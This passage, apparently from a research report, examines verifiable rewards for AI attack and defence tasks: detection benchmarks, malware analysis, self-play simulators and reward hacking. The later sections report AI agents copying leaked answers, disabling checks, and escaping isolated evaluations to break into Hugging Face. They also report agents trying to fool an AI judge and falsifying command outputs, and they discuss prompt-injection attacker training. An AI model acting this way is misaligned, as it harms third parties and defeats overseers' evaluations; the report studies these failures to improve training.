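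Replay works especially well for detection rules, which are small programs that raise an alert when log events match a pattern. A checker can run a new rule on a recorded attack and on harmless logs, then count the hits and false alarms. In *CTI-REALM*, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues have AI agents read reports about attackers' methods and write detection rules, then score them using emulated attacks on Linux and cloud systems. Writing rules is therefore one of the easier detection tasks to check. As with patches, though, a rule can pass the test and still miss real attacks. It might match the name of the attacker's machine in the recording, which would be different in the next attack.

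### From a single alert to an open search

Recent benchmarks differ in how much information the model gets before it starts. Jajodia and colleagues' benchmark, SIABench, includes 135 alerts from network-monitoring software. The model receives each alert with the recorded traffic and has to say whether the alert is real. GPT-5 was right on 98 of 100 alerts from one dataset, where half the alerts were real, and on 34 of 35 from CICIDS2017, where five were real.

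These scores look better than they are. Answering "false alarm" to all 35 alerts would score 85.7%, the same as the model DeepSeek-Reasoner. Jajodia and colleagues also relied on CICIDS2017's own labels. GPT-5 correctly dismissed all 80 false alerts in the two sets, but by the rule of three its error rate on false alerts could still be as high as 3.75%. It could therefore pass on as many as 375 of the 10,000 false alerts in Epp's example along with the nine or ten real ones, though that would still save analysts a great deal of work.

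SIABench also has 25 longer investigations with 229 questions, taken from platforms that train human analysts. The original questions often gave away part of the answer. A model asked "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" can infer that somebody scanned the network, so Jajodia and colleagues added an earlier question about whether there was any evidence of a scan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. It correctly answered 81.7% of the questions in an average case but solved only 8 of the 25 cases completely. Every case contains a real attack and intact evidence, so the model never has to conclude that nothing happened or that records are missing.

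Another weakness of public exercises is that models may have already seen the answers. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) found in *Beyond Success Rate* that models could answer many questions from a public Splunk exercise without opening its logs. Jajodia and colleagues removed names and renamed files to reduce this risk.

Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) generated new questions automatically for *ExCyTIn-Bench*. They staged eight attacks, modelled on real ones, against a fictional company in Microsoft's cloud and collected 57 tables of logs. They drew a graph linking each alert to the accounts, machines and addresses it mentioned. For each question, they picked two alerts, described the first to the model and asked for a detail connected to the second. The path between the two alerts in the graph supplied the answer and the steps towards it. This produced 7,542 questions, of which 589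 form the test.

The path also allows partial credit. The correct answer scores 1. If the answer is wrong but includes facts from earlier steps on the path, the last step before the answer adds 0.4, the one before that adds 0.4² = 0.16, and so on. A model that reported both of those facts but not the answer would score 0.56. Partial credit never reaches 0.67, even on a long path, so a correct answer always scores higher. These rewards would suit training, because a group of attempts that all fail could still receive different scores. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606.

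Wu and colleagues also tested how much the model depended on existing alerts. GPT-4o scored 0.459 with only the alerts, 0.213 with only the raw logs and 0.260 with both. All the answers come from the alert tables, so every question concerns something a security tool has already detected. The benchmark measures how well a model can trace an attack from one alert to the next, but not whether it would notice an attack that raised no alert.

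Another of their experiments shows how useful a checker is during an investigation. GPT-4o scored 0.354 with one attempt per question and a prompt containing worked examples. It scored 0.563 when it could try up to three times, with the benchmark's reward determining whether it needed another attempt. A real analyst has no such signal that their first conclusion was wrong.

The hardest of these tasks is threat hunting, in which the defender searches raw logs without an alert or a question to start from. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) replayed 106 recorded attack procedures inside databases of 75,000 to 135,000 log records, with times shifted and names disguised so that models could not rely on details of the original recordings. Each model had to search the database and submit the exact time of every malicious event. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, found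 3.8% of the malicious events on average, and no run by any model found them all. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events for every attack tactic, such as stealing passwords or moving between machines. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that threshold for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models did not reach it for any.

MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* gives a very different figure for the same model, an average success of 46%. That figure apparently averages the results for each tactic, so a tactic with thousands of events counts no more than one with ten. Neither figure measures whether the model would have noticed the intrusion at all, which is what a defender most wants to know. One attack can leave hundreds of events, and finding a few of them may be enough to start an investigation. The benchmark comes from Simbian, a company that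 sells AI agents for defence and benefits if general models do badly. Newer models may also do better.

Chona and colleagues packaged the benchmark as a reinforcement-learning environment, so developers could train models on it. But its labels come from Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. If no rule matches a malicious event, the event has no label, and a model that finds it gets no credit. Training could at best teach a model to detect what those rules already detect, and a defender can run the rules directly for far less. The pass mark depends only on how many malicious events the model finds, so a training reward based on it would need a penalty for false alarms.

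After an investigation, a defender has to explain what happened. In *SecRespond* (2026), agents examine a simulated network after a break-in and write an incident report, which an AI judge marks against a list of checkpoints. Writing a report is a more realistic task than listing times, but the judge can make mistakes, and a true finding that isn't among the checkpoints may get no credit.

### Training on labels

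So far, developers have tested models on these tasks more than they have trained them. Canale's experiment with sorting alerts is one exception, and *Minerva* is a larger one. Its 16 training tasks use 32,000 examples from public catalogues, and in each task the model turns a text about security into a standard label. The model might read a description of a flaw and name the type of weakness, or read about an attacker's behaviour and name the technique. On some tasks, the checker gives partial credit for a near miss.

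Some labels are so rare that none of a model's eight attempts gets the answer fully right. In these cases, MinervaRL shows the right label to a slowly updated copy of the model and prompts it to explain why the label fits. If an explanation passes the checks, the model trains on it as an answer to the original question, without the hint. The model can then learn from tasks on which ordinary GRPO often gets no signal.

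The table shows average scores for the four small open models in the study.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | MinervaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the technique in a description of an attack | 9.0 | 20.3 | 31.9 |
| Name the technique that a detection rule looks for | 7.3 | 19.0 | 27.5 |
| Answer questions about threat reports | 60.1 | 63.6 | 62.7 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 36.7 | 48.2 | 52.5 |

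Verifiable rewards can improve a defensive skill considerably. The gains were large on tests that resembled the training tasks and small on the questions about threat reports, which require broader reasoning. Even those questions are multiple-choice, and SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* criticises the test for turning defenders' work into an exam. Some of the improvement may come from learning to write answers in the required format, because the scorer treats answers it cannot parse as empty.

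Labelling is still a more limited task than catching an intruder, because in all of *Minerva*'s tasks someone has already noticed the flaw or attack and described it in words. The model never has to search through harmless events, so the base-rate problem does not arise, and it can choose only from techniques already in the catalogue. Accurate labels help defenders share information and find the right countermeasure once someone has detected the attack.

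### Stronger evidence about malware

A verdict on a suspicious file is easier to check than a verdict on a log, because the defender has the whole file. An analyst can take it apart, run it on an isolated machine and repeat the test as often as necessary. A log is only a partial record of an event that has already ended.

Microsoft's Project Ire uses this advantage. It translates a file's machine instructions into a more readable form, examines the program function by function and records each finding in a "chain of evidence". A validator then compares the claims in its report with that evidence and with statements from human experts. In one report, the agent claimed that some code was meant to hinder analysts, and the validator marked this as unsupported. Microsoft's *Project Ire*, a later description, explains that the validator is meant to keep the agent from going beyond its evidence.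 One of the agent's reports on malware from a sophisticated attack group was strong enough to justify blocking the file automatically.

Even so, Microsoft writes that malware classification "lacks a computable validator". Tools can confirm what a program does, but many behaviours occur in both harmless and malicious software, so deciding whether a program is malicious still requires judgement. Microsoft tested the agent on two sets of files.

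| Test | Flagged files that were malicious | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Windows drivers | 98% | 83% | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files that other automated tools could not classify | 89% | 26% | 4% |

The 98% that Epp cites comes from the easier test. Both sets also contained far more malware than a typical computer does. The figures imply that about 55% of the harder files were malicious. If only one file in 1,000 were malicious and the other rates stayed the same, the share of flagged files that were malicious would fall from 89% to less than 1%:

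(0.26 × 0.55) ÷ (0.26 × 0.55 + 0.04 × 0.45) ≈ 0.89

(0.26 × 0.001) ÷ (0.26 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.999) ≈ 0.006

This matters less if Microsoft uses the agent only on files that other tools have already found suspicious, as in the harder test.

Developers could adapt the validator to log investigations by requiring an agent to cite the events behind each claim. A program could then reject any invented events. But this check cannot detect what a report omits, so if it were the only reward, a model could score well by making a few safe claims and overlooking everything else. Project Ire already missed about three quarters of the malware in the harder test.

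## Training defenders against simulated attackers

Real logs seldom show which events were part of an attack. If a developer puts an attacking AI agent and a defending one in the same simulated network, the attacker's record of its actions supplies the missing labels, and the developer can reward the defender for stopping those actions. When both agents learn, researchers call this self-play or co-training. Saghir compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Anyone can verify who won a chess game, even though nobody can verify that a particular move was the best one.

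### The training loop

Much of the research uses simulators from the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests in automated network defence. The CAGE 2 network has 13 computers (hosts) in three sections: one for users, one for the enterprise's shared machines and one for operations. The attacker starts in the user section and tries to reach and disrupt a server in the operations section.

An episode might last 100 steps. In each step, the attacker (the red agent) takes an action such as scanning or breaking into a host. The defender (the blue agent) receives four bits about each host and chooses one of 145 actions, such as placing a decoy, removing malicious software or restoring a host to a clean state. The simulator then updates the simulated computer network and scores the defender. Some simulators add green agents, which imitate ordinary users. The defender is usually a small neural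 network, not a language model, and training adjusts it to raise its total score. CAGE 2's attackers are fixed programs that do not learn.

A simple score for one episode could be

score = −(c × C) − (d × D) − (n × N)

C counts compromised hosts, adding one for each step that each host spends under the attacker's control. D counts hosts out of service in the same way, and N is the number of needless actions. The weights c, d and n set the price of each. Suppose that three defenders produce these results (the numbers are invented):

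| Defender | C | D | N | Score if c, d, n = 1, 1, 1 | Score if 5, 1, 1 | Score if 1, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 100 | 0 | 0 | −100 | −500 | **−100** |
| Acts on strong evidence | 40 | 10 | 5 | **−55** | −215 | −115 |
| Restores hosts constantly | 10 | 60 | 50 | −120 | **−160** | −560 |

Each set of weights makes a different defender the best. With the last set, training would favour a defender that does nothing.

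CAGE 2's actual reward has similar penalties. At each step, the defender loses 0.1 points for a compromised user computer, 1 point for a compromised enterprise host and 10 points if the attacker disrupts the operational server. The defender also loses 1 point for restoring a host, as much as for leaving a user computer compromised for ten steps.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A dense reward, like CAGE 2's, assigns a value to many states and actions, while a sparse reward gives points only for a few outcomes. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared the two in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2, and in Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator, with networks of 2 to 50 hosts. They trained 25 defenders for each reward and set-up, and tested each for 1,000 episodes.

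The researchers used a separate measure to compare defenders trained on different rewards. They counted compromised hosts both during and at the end of each step and took the higher number, because an ordinary simulator would miss a host that the attacker takes and the defender restores within the same step. The table gives the average count. The "worst outcome" is the loss of every host in Yawning Titan and disruption of the operational server in MiniCAGE.

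| Reward in each step | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: +1 if the network is safe | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| Sparse: +1 if safe, −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Sparse: −1 for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| Dense: −1 for each compromised host | 6.29 | Not tested |
| Dense: penalties for compromised hosts and for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |

Rewarding the defender for a safe network worked best in both simulators. One reason is that each episode starts with a safe network, so the defender earns the reward immediately and can learn what makes it stop. A penalty for only the worst outcome gives the defender less to learn from as it improves.

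Dense rewards can also lead the defender to a poor strategy. With CAGE 2's dense rewards, defenders made 57 of their 86 restorations per episode on enterprise hosts, after the attacker had left the users' section. Defenders that earned points only for a safe network made 63 of their 66 restorations on users' computers, which kept the attacker further from the server. They restored fewer hosts overall, although they were not penalised for restoring.

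The advantage is clear in Yawning Titan but small in MiniCAGE, where the confidence intervals overlap. In the worst 5% of MiniCAGE results, the sparse reward for a safe network did worse than the standard reward, with 3.11 compromised hosts against 2.02. The choice of measure also affects which defender looks best:

| MiniCAGE defender's reward | Compromised hosts | Mean CAGE 2 score per step | Median CAGE 2 score per step | Server disruptions per episode |
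|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if safe | **1.29** | −1.37 | −0.97 | 0.28 |
| +1 if safe, −1 for the worst outcome | 1.35 | −1.01 | **−0.96** | 2.56 |
| CAGE 2's standard reward | 1.41 | **−0.99** | −1.09 | **0.03** |

The count of compromised hosts gives a user's laptop the same weight as the operational server, so an organisation that cares mainly about the server would prefer the standard reward. Bates and colleagues suggest that a defender trained with the standard reward may protect the server by letting the attacker stay in the enterprise section, which they consider untenable in a real network.

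Still, "no host is compromised" is a universal goal, and the simulator can check it at every step because it records the state of every host. A simulated defender can therefore have a pass-or-fail reward as clear as a captured flag, but a defender on a real network has no such record of its hosts.

### What the simulators get wrong

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* reports on a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists. They distinguish faults in the simulated network, including its attackers and users, from faults in how the simulator turns network defence into a learning task. An attacker that always follows the same plan is a fault of the first kind, because defenders may learn to counter that plan and little else. If a simulator has no ordinary users, the defender can learn to block attacks in ways that would disrupt people's work on a real network.

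Faults in the learning task include "magic" observations, which give the defender information that no monitoring tool could reliably detect, such as which hosts the attacker controls. Most simulators also make the attacker and defender take turns, and assume that a scan takes as long as a full restoration. Episodes end after a fixed number of steps, whereas some real intruders wait for months before acting.

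McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*, checked 66 influential papers for 11 common faults. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. In 71% of the papers, the researchers did not clearly show that training had settled on a stable strategy. Two thirds did not adequately account for differences between training runs, and 41% used environments that were too simple in at least some respects. The review also covers research on attack, so it does not show that defensive research is worse.

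The reviewers demonstrated some of these faults in MiniCAGE, which has two attackers. B-line heads straight for the operational server, while Meander tries to take over the whole network on the way. The best possible score is 0.

| Attacker in training | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 |

A defender trained against both attackers did better against each one than a defender trained only against the other, but worse than a defender trained only against that attacker. When a defender that had always moved before the attacker had to move second, its score fell from −17.2 to −72.7.

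### Attackers that learn

A trained attacker can exploit a defender's weaknesses, which B-line and Meander do not try to do. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) used verifiable rewards to train a separate attacker, from a small language model, against each of five existing defenders. In CAGE 4, a later challenge with several cooperating defenders, the trained attackers increased four defenders' losses by between 138% and 930% compared with the standard attacker, with an average increase of 628%. In another simulator, CyberWheel, the defender's score fell from 4,575 to 36.

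The percentages are large partly because the standard attacker did little damage. The defenders also could not adapt, while the attacker had many attempts to learn how they behaved. But the same language model without this training increased the CAGE 4 losses by only 183% on average, so the training did make the attacker more damaging. This suggests that verifiable rewards can improve attack against a defender that responds, at least in a simulator. Masukawa and colleagues propose training defenders against such attackers but did not do so.

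*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) co-trains language models as attacker and defender in code review. The attacker changes a real program and tries to hide a known type of weakness in the change. It earns a reward only if the program still builds, passes its tests and does the required job, and a real exploit works. The path of the exploit shows where the weakness is, so the checker can also reward the defender for locating it. About 30% of the changes are harmless, and the defender loses points for flagging them.

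On four applications it had not seen in training, the co-trained defender reached a balanced accuracy of 64.8%. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on vulnerable and harmless changes, so guessing scores 50%.) A defender trained in the ordinary way on labelled examples reached 59.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8, without special training, reached 60.4%. A second co-trained defender, which searched whole programs, found 23 of 172 known vulnerabilities. The same model found 10 after training on labelled examples and 7 before either kind of training.

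The largest example concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI trained an attacker against several defenders at once, using about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. A defender earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it cannot succeed by refusing everything. OpenAI used the attacker to help train GPT-5.6, which was then its most robust model against prompt injection, but says that robustness "remains far from solved".

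### Saghir's objections

Saghir considers self-play powerful but gives five reasons why it does not fully solve the defender's problem.

The defender can learn only from attacks that the red agent can make. Saghir gives the examples of SolarWinds, in which intruders tampered with a software supplier's updates, and Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging tool. The MiniCAGE results support this objection, but some trained defenders do cope with unfamiliar attacks. In *CoDeL* (2026), a co-trained defender faced new prompt injections that adapted to its defences. These attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% against the best rival defence. In *PoolFlip* (2025), defenders trained against varied attackers in a simplified security game were twice as effective as the baselines against an unfamiliar attack. But both tests used new versions of a familiar problem, so they are weak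 evidence of how a defender would cope with a method as different as SolarWinds.

Saghir's second objection is that real attackers can exploit whatever the simulator leaves out. For code, developers can largely avoid this by running real programs, as Pahwa and colleagues did, but it is harder to avoid for networks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put language-model defenders into realistic networks, and the defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, depending on the scenario. But the researchers did not train these defenders there, and according to the paper, co-training by reinforcement learning has stayed in abstract simulations. A British defence programme had some success moving a defender from a simulator to a more realistic system, although this took considerable engineering.

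Self-play also changes the question from whether the defence is complete to whether the red agent is complete, and neither can be proved. The second question is easier to make progress on, because one successful attack from any source shows that the red agent lacked something, and developers can add that attack to the training. A high score doesn't show that the defender has improved. Pahwa and colleagues warn that the defender's reward also rises when the attacker stops improving, so they measured progress against older attackers and one kept out of training.

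Networks, software and attackers change after training, unlike the rules of chess. *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks* (Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues, 2025) reports that defenders did better in unfamiliar conditions if their training had varied the network, the attacker's behaviour and the defender's goals than if they had trained on one scenario. Saghir warns that self-play can narrow to a few strategies. To counter this, Pahwa and colleagues keep four attackers and four defenders, and replace the weakest every 50 rounds. Neither method prepares a defender for every future change, so organisations would still need to retest and retrain their defenders.

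Saghir's last objection is that nobody can verify the reward itself. Someone has to decide, for example, how much reward a defender gets for noticing an intruder after six months. Sparse rewards require fewer such decisions but do not eliminate them, as the different winners in MiniCAGE show. Partial credit for attacks, as in ExploitBench, involves similar decisions, but the finished exploit still either works or fails.

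Saghir concludes that self-play makes defence "measurably improvable, not verifiably complete". A developer can measure how often a defender stops particular attackers, how much disruption the defender causes and whether training improves either result. But even a perfect record against one red agent doesn't show how often the defender would stop an attacker who uses other methods or studies it first. Defenders therefore have a reward to train on, but how useful it is depends on how closely the simulated attackers and networks resemble the real ones.

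## Agents that satisfy the checker without doing the task

A reward teaches a model the intended skill only if the model needs that skill to earn the reward. Over thousands of attempts, a model may find an easier way to earn it. This is called specification gaming, or reward hacking when training rewards it, and it happens in both attack and defence tasks.

| What goes wrong | In an attack task | In a repair task |
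|---|---|---|
| The answer is available somewhere | The agent finds the flag in a published solution | The agent copies the published fix |
| The test is too narrow | The agent takes the server down without using the intended flaw | The agent deletes the check that was failing |
| The agent can reach the scoring system | The agent gets the flag from the machine that runs the test | The agent edits the tests |

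### Answers the agent can look up

In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the records of its own evaluations for cheating. On 40 capture-the-flag tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded three times by finding the flag or a full solution online, and OpenAI's older model o3 did so once. On 498 tasks of repairing ordinary bugs, o3 twice found a newer version of the program and read how its developers had fixed the bug.

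Xiaomi saw the same behaviour in its own models. *MiMo-V2.6* describes five cases, each from a different open-source Python project. The model had to repair an old version of the software, but it searched for newer code or for the developers' discussion of the bug. The repairs were not security patches, but known security flaws usually have published fixes too. A copied fix may be correct, but training then rewards the model for looking fixes up, which does not help with a new flaw that nobody has fixed.

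In an earlier stage of training, Xiaomi included examples in which the model notices that it is about to cheat and returns to the task. It also removed leftover files and later version history that could reveal the fix, and blocked internet access. The AI agent that repeatedly searched these environments for loopholes started from known leaks and found many others that Xiaomi had not seen during training.

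A model can still discover new shortcuts as it improves, so Xiaomi kept checking attempts during training. When an AI grader confirmed that an attempt at a coding task had relied on a leaked answer, it set the reward to zero. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass and the grader finds that one of them used a leaked answer. Under the GRPO formula, that attempt's advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.48, so training now discourages the shortcut.

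Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run for both models that Xiaomi trained. Each step had about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would be about 500 per step. The 2% figure leaves out any cheating that the grader missed, which would have kept its full reward.

### Tests that are too narrow

In CVE-Bench, another set of tasks that CAISI examined, an agent must use a known flaw to cause a particular effect on a server. The checker checks only for the effect. On some of the 15 tasks, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused the effect without using the flaw. In one task, the agent was supposed to use a flaw that makes the server hang, but GPT-4o overloaded the server until it stopped responding. This is still a real attack, but it requires much less skill. A checker that accepts any crash has a similar weakness, since the model can keep collecting the reward for one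 easy bug.

Narrow tests let through wrong patches in repair tasks. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of the 498 repair tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but would not have solved the problem. In one, a failed internal check stopped the program, and the model disabled the check.

Xiaomi's experience suggests that training on tests alone makes this worse. Its auditors found that models trained without an AI grader to compare their patches increasingly hid errors, loosened input checks and changed settings to suit the test. Loosening input checks is especially risky in security because many attacks depend on input that a program should have rejected. Models trained with the grader tended to write smaller, more precise patches.

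### Scoring systems the agent can reach

OpenAI's (2024) safety report on the model o1-preview describes an early example. In one capture-the-flag test, a fault prevented the target from starting. The model scanned the network to find out why and found a management tool that the testers had left open by mistake. It used the tool to start a new copy of the target in a way that revealed the flag. OpenAI considered this benign and similar to ordinary troubleshooting, and the evaluation system remained secure. OpenAI saw no such behaviour when it tested the next version, o1, on its security tasks.

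The UK's AISI reported a more serious case in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. A configuration error had made a task impossible, and the model attempting it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

The largest known case happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They left messages for one another through a shared service that supplied software packages, then used previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 10 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran commands on its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of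 OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI allowed outside researchers to study the agents' messages and written reasoning. The results, written up for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those who joined seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

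The agents had already worked out, within hours, how to produce ExploitGym's flags themselves. They did not expect this to be enough, because they had read that the published version of ExploitGym uses an AI judge to reject flags not captured through the intended flaw. They therefore looked for ways to fool the judge, and hoped that data on Hugging Face would show them how the scoring worked.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on attempts to look up solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts are compatible because different agents gave different reasons. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the METR report, writes that the agents' most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it, and that another was to find solutions to specific tasks. METR's investigators read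 only part of the material themselves and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. But OpenAI also found that many agents continued the attack after they had the right flag, which supports METR's conclusion.

The attack did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not include the AI judge, so the flags the agents had produced would have passed.

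The incident also exposed a weakness in using an AI judge. A judge that reads the transcript of an attempt relies on it being accurate, but in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, agents had falsified the output of some of their own commands. The falsifications that the investigators found were small tests, and none faked a whole solution. Another reason to check the actual outcome, according to Brumley, is that models readily claim to have hacked a system without showing it.

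### Impossible tasks and training

The o1-preview, AISI and Hugging Face cases all involved tasks that the agents could not solve as intended. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the July incident. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Impossible tasks are particularly harmful in training because they can only reinforce cheating. When every attempt fails honestly, the model learns nothing, but if a single attempt cheats and passes, GRPO gives it a large advantage because success is rare.

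This may affect exploitation more than repair. A repair task built from a known flaw comes with the developers' fix, which shows that a solution exists. An exploitation task often has no such proof, because some flaws cannot be turned into a working attack, and Wijk and colleagues point out that it is not always easy to tell which.

OpenAI found signs that training had encouraged the behaviour behind the July incident. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. According to OpenAI's technical report, it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned the reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website did not allow, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main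 model in the incident. OpenAI concludes only that the rewards may have contributed to the behaviour, since it did not train a comparison model without them.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as processing data, investigating logs and making programs faster. Each task could be solved honestly but also offered shortcuts. In one log task, o3 copied its answer from a file that belonged to the grader.

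Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share a base model. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. On the log tasks, which resemble some of a defender's work, the rates were 0.8% and 14.0%.

The table compares the standard tasks with harder versions that had the same shortcuts but needed more honest work.

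| Model | Shortcuts on standard tasks | Shortcuts on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models differ in all of their later training, so Thaman does not attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning. The two Claude models were also trained with reinforcement learning, but took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. This suggests that other parts of training can largely suppress this behaviour. The rise in shortcuts on harder tasks fits the security incidents, in which agents turned to cheating when the honest route was blocked.

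Better test environments also reduced shortcuts. When Thaman restricted access to files, protected the scoring system and checked each step, the average rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed about as many tasks as before (82.8%, compared with 83.2%), so the changes did not make the tasks noticeably harder to solve honestly.

### Does gaming weaken the asymmetry?

The argument for faster progress in attack depends on reliable checkers, and the checkers for attack tasks are less reliable if models can game them. There is good evidence that models try to do this. AISI examined five models on capture-the-flag tasks and found that all sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Most attempts may fail, since CAISI found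 that successful cheating was relatively rare. All 14 models it checked had tried to guess flags, but none had guessed correctly.

A model trained to break into systems might also become better at breaking into its scorer, though the evidence for this is weaker. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, and attributes much of the variation to how developers trained each model. But a more skilled model could succeed more often without trying more often. In the July incident, agents used the skills under test against the systems around them, but this does not show that training on attack tasks makes such behaviour more likely than training on repair would. To test that, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on attack tasks and another on repair, then give both the same opportunities to cheat.

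One argument for the asymmetry is that an agent must still break in somehow to capture a flag, whereas a patch that games the test may fix nothing. This is often true when the test is too narrow. GPT-4o did take the server offline, and the extra flags in ExploitGym's published results mostly came from other real flaws, but o4-mini disabled a check without fixing the underlying bug.

The reply fails when the answer is available elsewhere. GPT-5 captured flags by reading about them, and the agents in July could produce flags without attacking the target. A repair agent that copies the official fix has at least produced a working patch, which is more useful than a flag obtained in these ways, although neither shows that the model has learned the intended skill.

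Developers can prevent many leaks in both attack and defence tasks by removing the answers and protecting the scorer. Narrow tests remain a bigger problem for repair than for attack, because a good patch has to work on every input.

An isolated environment that stops a repair agent from downloading a fix may not contain an attack agent that is practising how to break out. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. These delays affected far more than attack training. Part of the problem may be easier to fix, since in a later test on ExploitGym, the models' tendency to compromise surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and supporting software used in OpenAI's public products.

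## Whether easier checking makes models learn faster

Even a checker that no model could game would support the argument only if it made models learn faster. Better checkers do speed up learning within a single task. In the experiments with deliberately faulty checkers, copies of one model were trained on the same programming problems, and those with the worst checkers learned least. But the first premise compares different tasks, which also differ in difficulty, in how much related material a model has already been trained on and in how much developers spend on them.

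In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei explains that a fast, accurate checker speeds up learning by giving a model more updates and letting it learn more from each. This requires enough tasks to check. The checkers in *Minerva* are fast and give the same result for the same answer, but one of its tasks, naming the technique that matches a secondary effect of exploiting a flaw, has only 64 training examples. By contrast, Xiaomi could choose from tens of thousands of flaws in OSS-Fuzz.

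### Xiaomi's scores before and after

At first sight, the results in *MiMo-V2.6* fit the premise well. The table compares Xiaomi's larger model with its predecessor.

| Test | What the model does | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw | 40.0 | 94.0 |
| ExploitGym | Turn a flaw into a working attack | 0.2 | 17.8 |
| ExploitBench | Gain control of V8 step by step | 16.6 | 47.9 |
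| DeepSWE | Complete long programming tasks | 19.0 | 71.9 |
| AutomationBench | Carry out office work across several applications | 16.0 | 53.1 |

The model's security scores rose steeply, but so did its other scores. Security made up only 4% of the reinforcement learning tasks, compared with 68% for coding, 13% for visual design, 12% for general tool use and 3% for following context. The model also improved at work that is hard to score automatically. Its score on GDPval-AA, which rates the quality of professional documents, rose from 1,107 to 1,673, close to Claude Opus 5's 1,708.

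Comparing two versions cannot isolate the effect of the reward, because reinforcement learning was only one stage in making the new model. Before it, Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6 on records of AI agents at work and then on examples to imitate. Afterwards, it added a stage of learning from other models. For DeepSWE, Xiaomi also gives the scores at the start and end of the reinforcement learning, which allows a rough division of the gain:

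before reinforcement learning: 58.4 − 19.0 = 39.4 points

during reinforcement learning: 72.6 − 58.4 = 14.2 points

Nearly three quarters of the gain came before the main run started. Checkers may still have contributed more than the remaining quarter, since some of the earlier examples may have come from models that had learned from checkers.

CyberGym also closely resembles the model's training tasks. Both sets of tasks come largely from OSS-Fuzz and ask for an input that triggers a described flaw. Xiaomi's smaller model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, scored 95.1 on CyberGym, slightly more than the larger model. But it scored only 6.0 on ExploitGym and 25.3 on ExploitBench, far below the larger model. Practice with a good checker may have been enough to bring both models close to the maximum score for triggering flaws, while turning flaws into attacks may have depended more on general ability.

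### Four training runs from one starting point

Xiaomi also ran an experiment closer to a controlled comparison. It trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, to imitate MiMo's work in four areas. It then ran a separate round of reinforcement learning on the resulting model for each area. The tests below resemble the training tasks.

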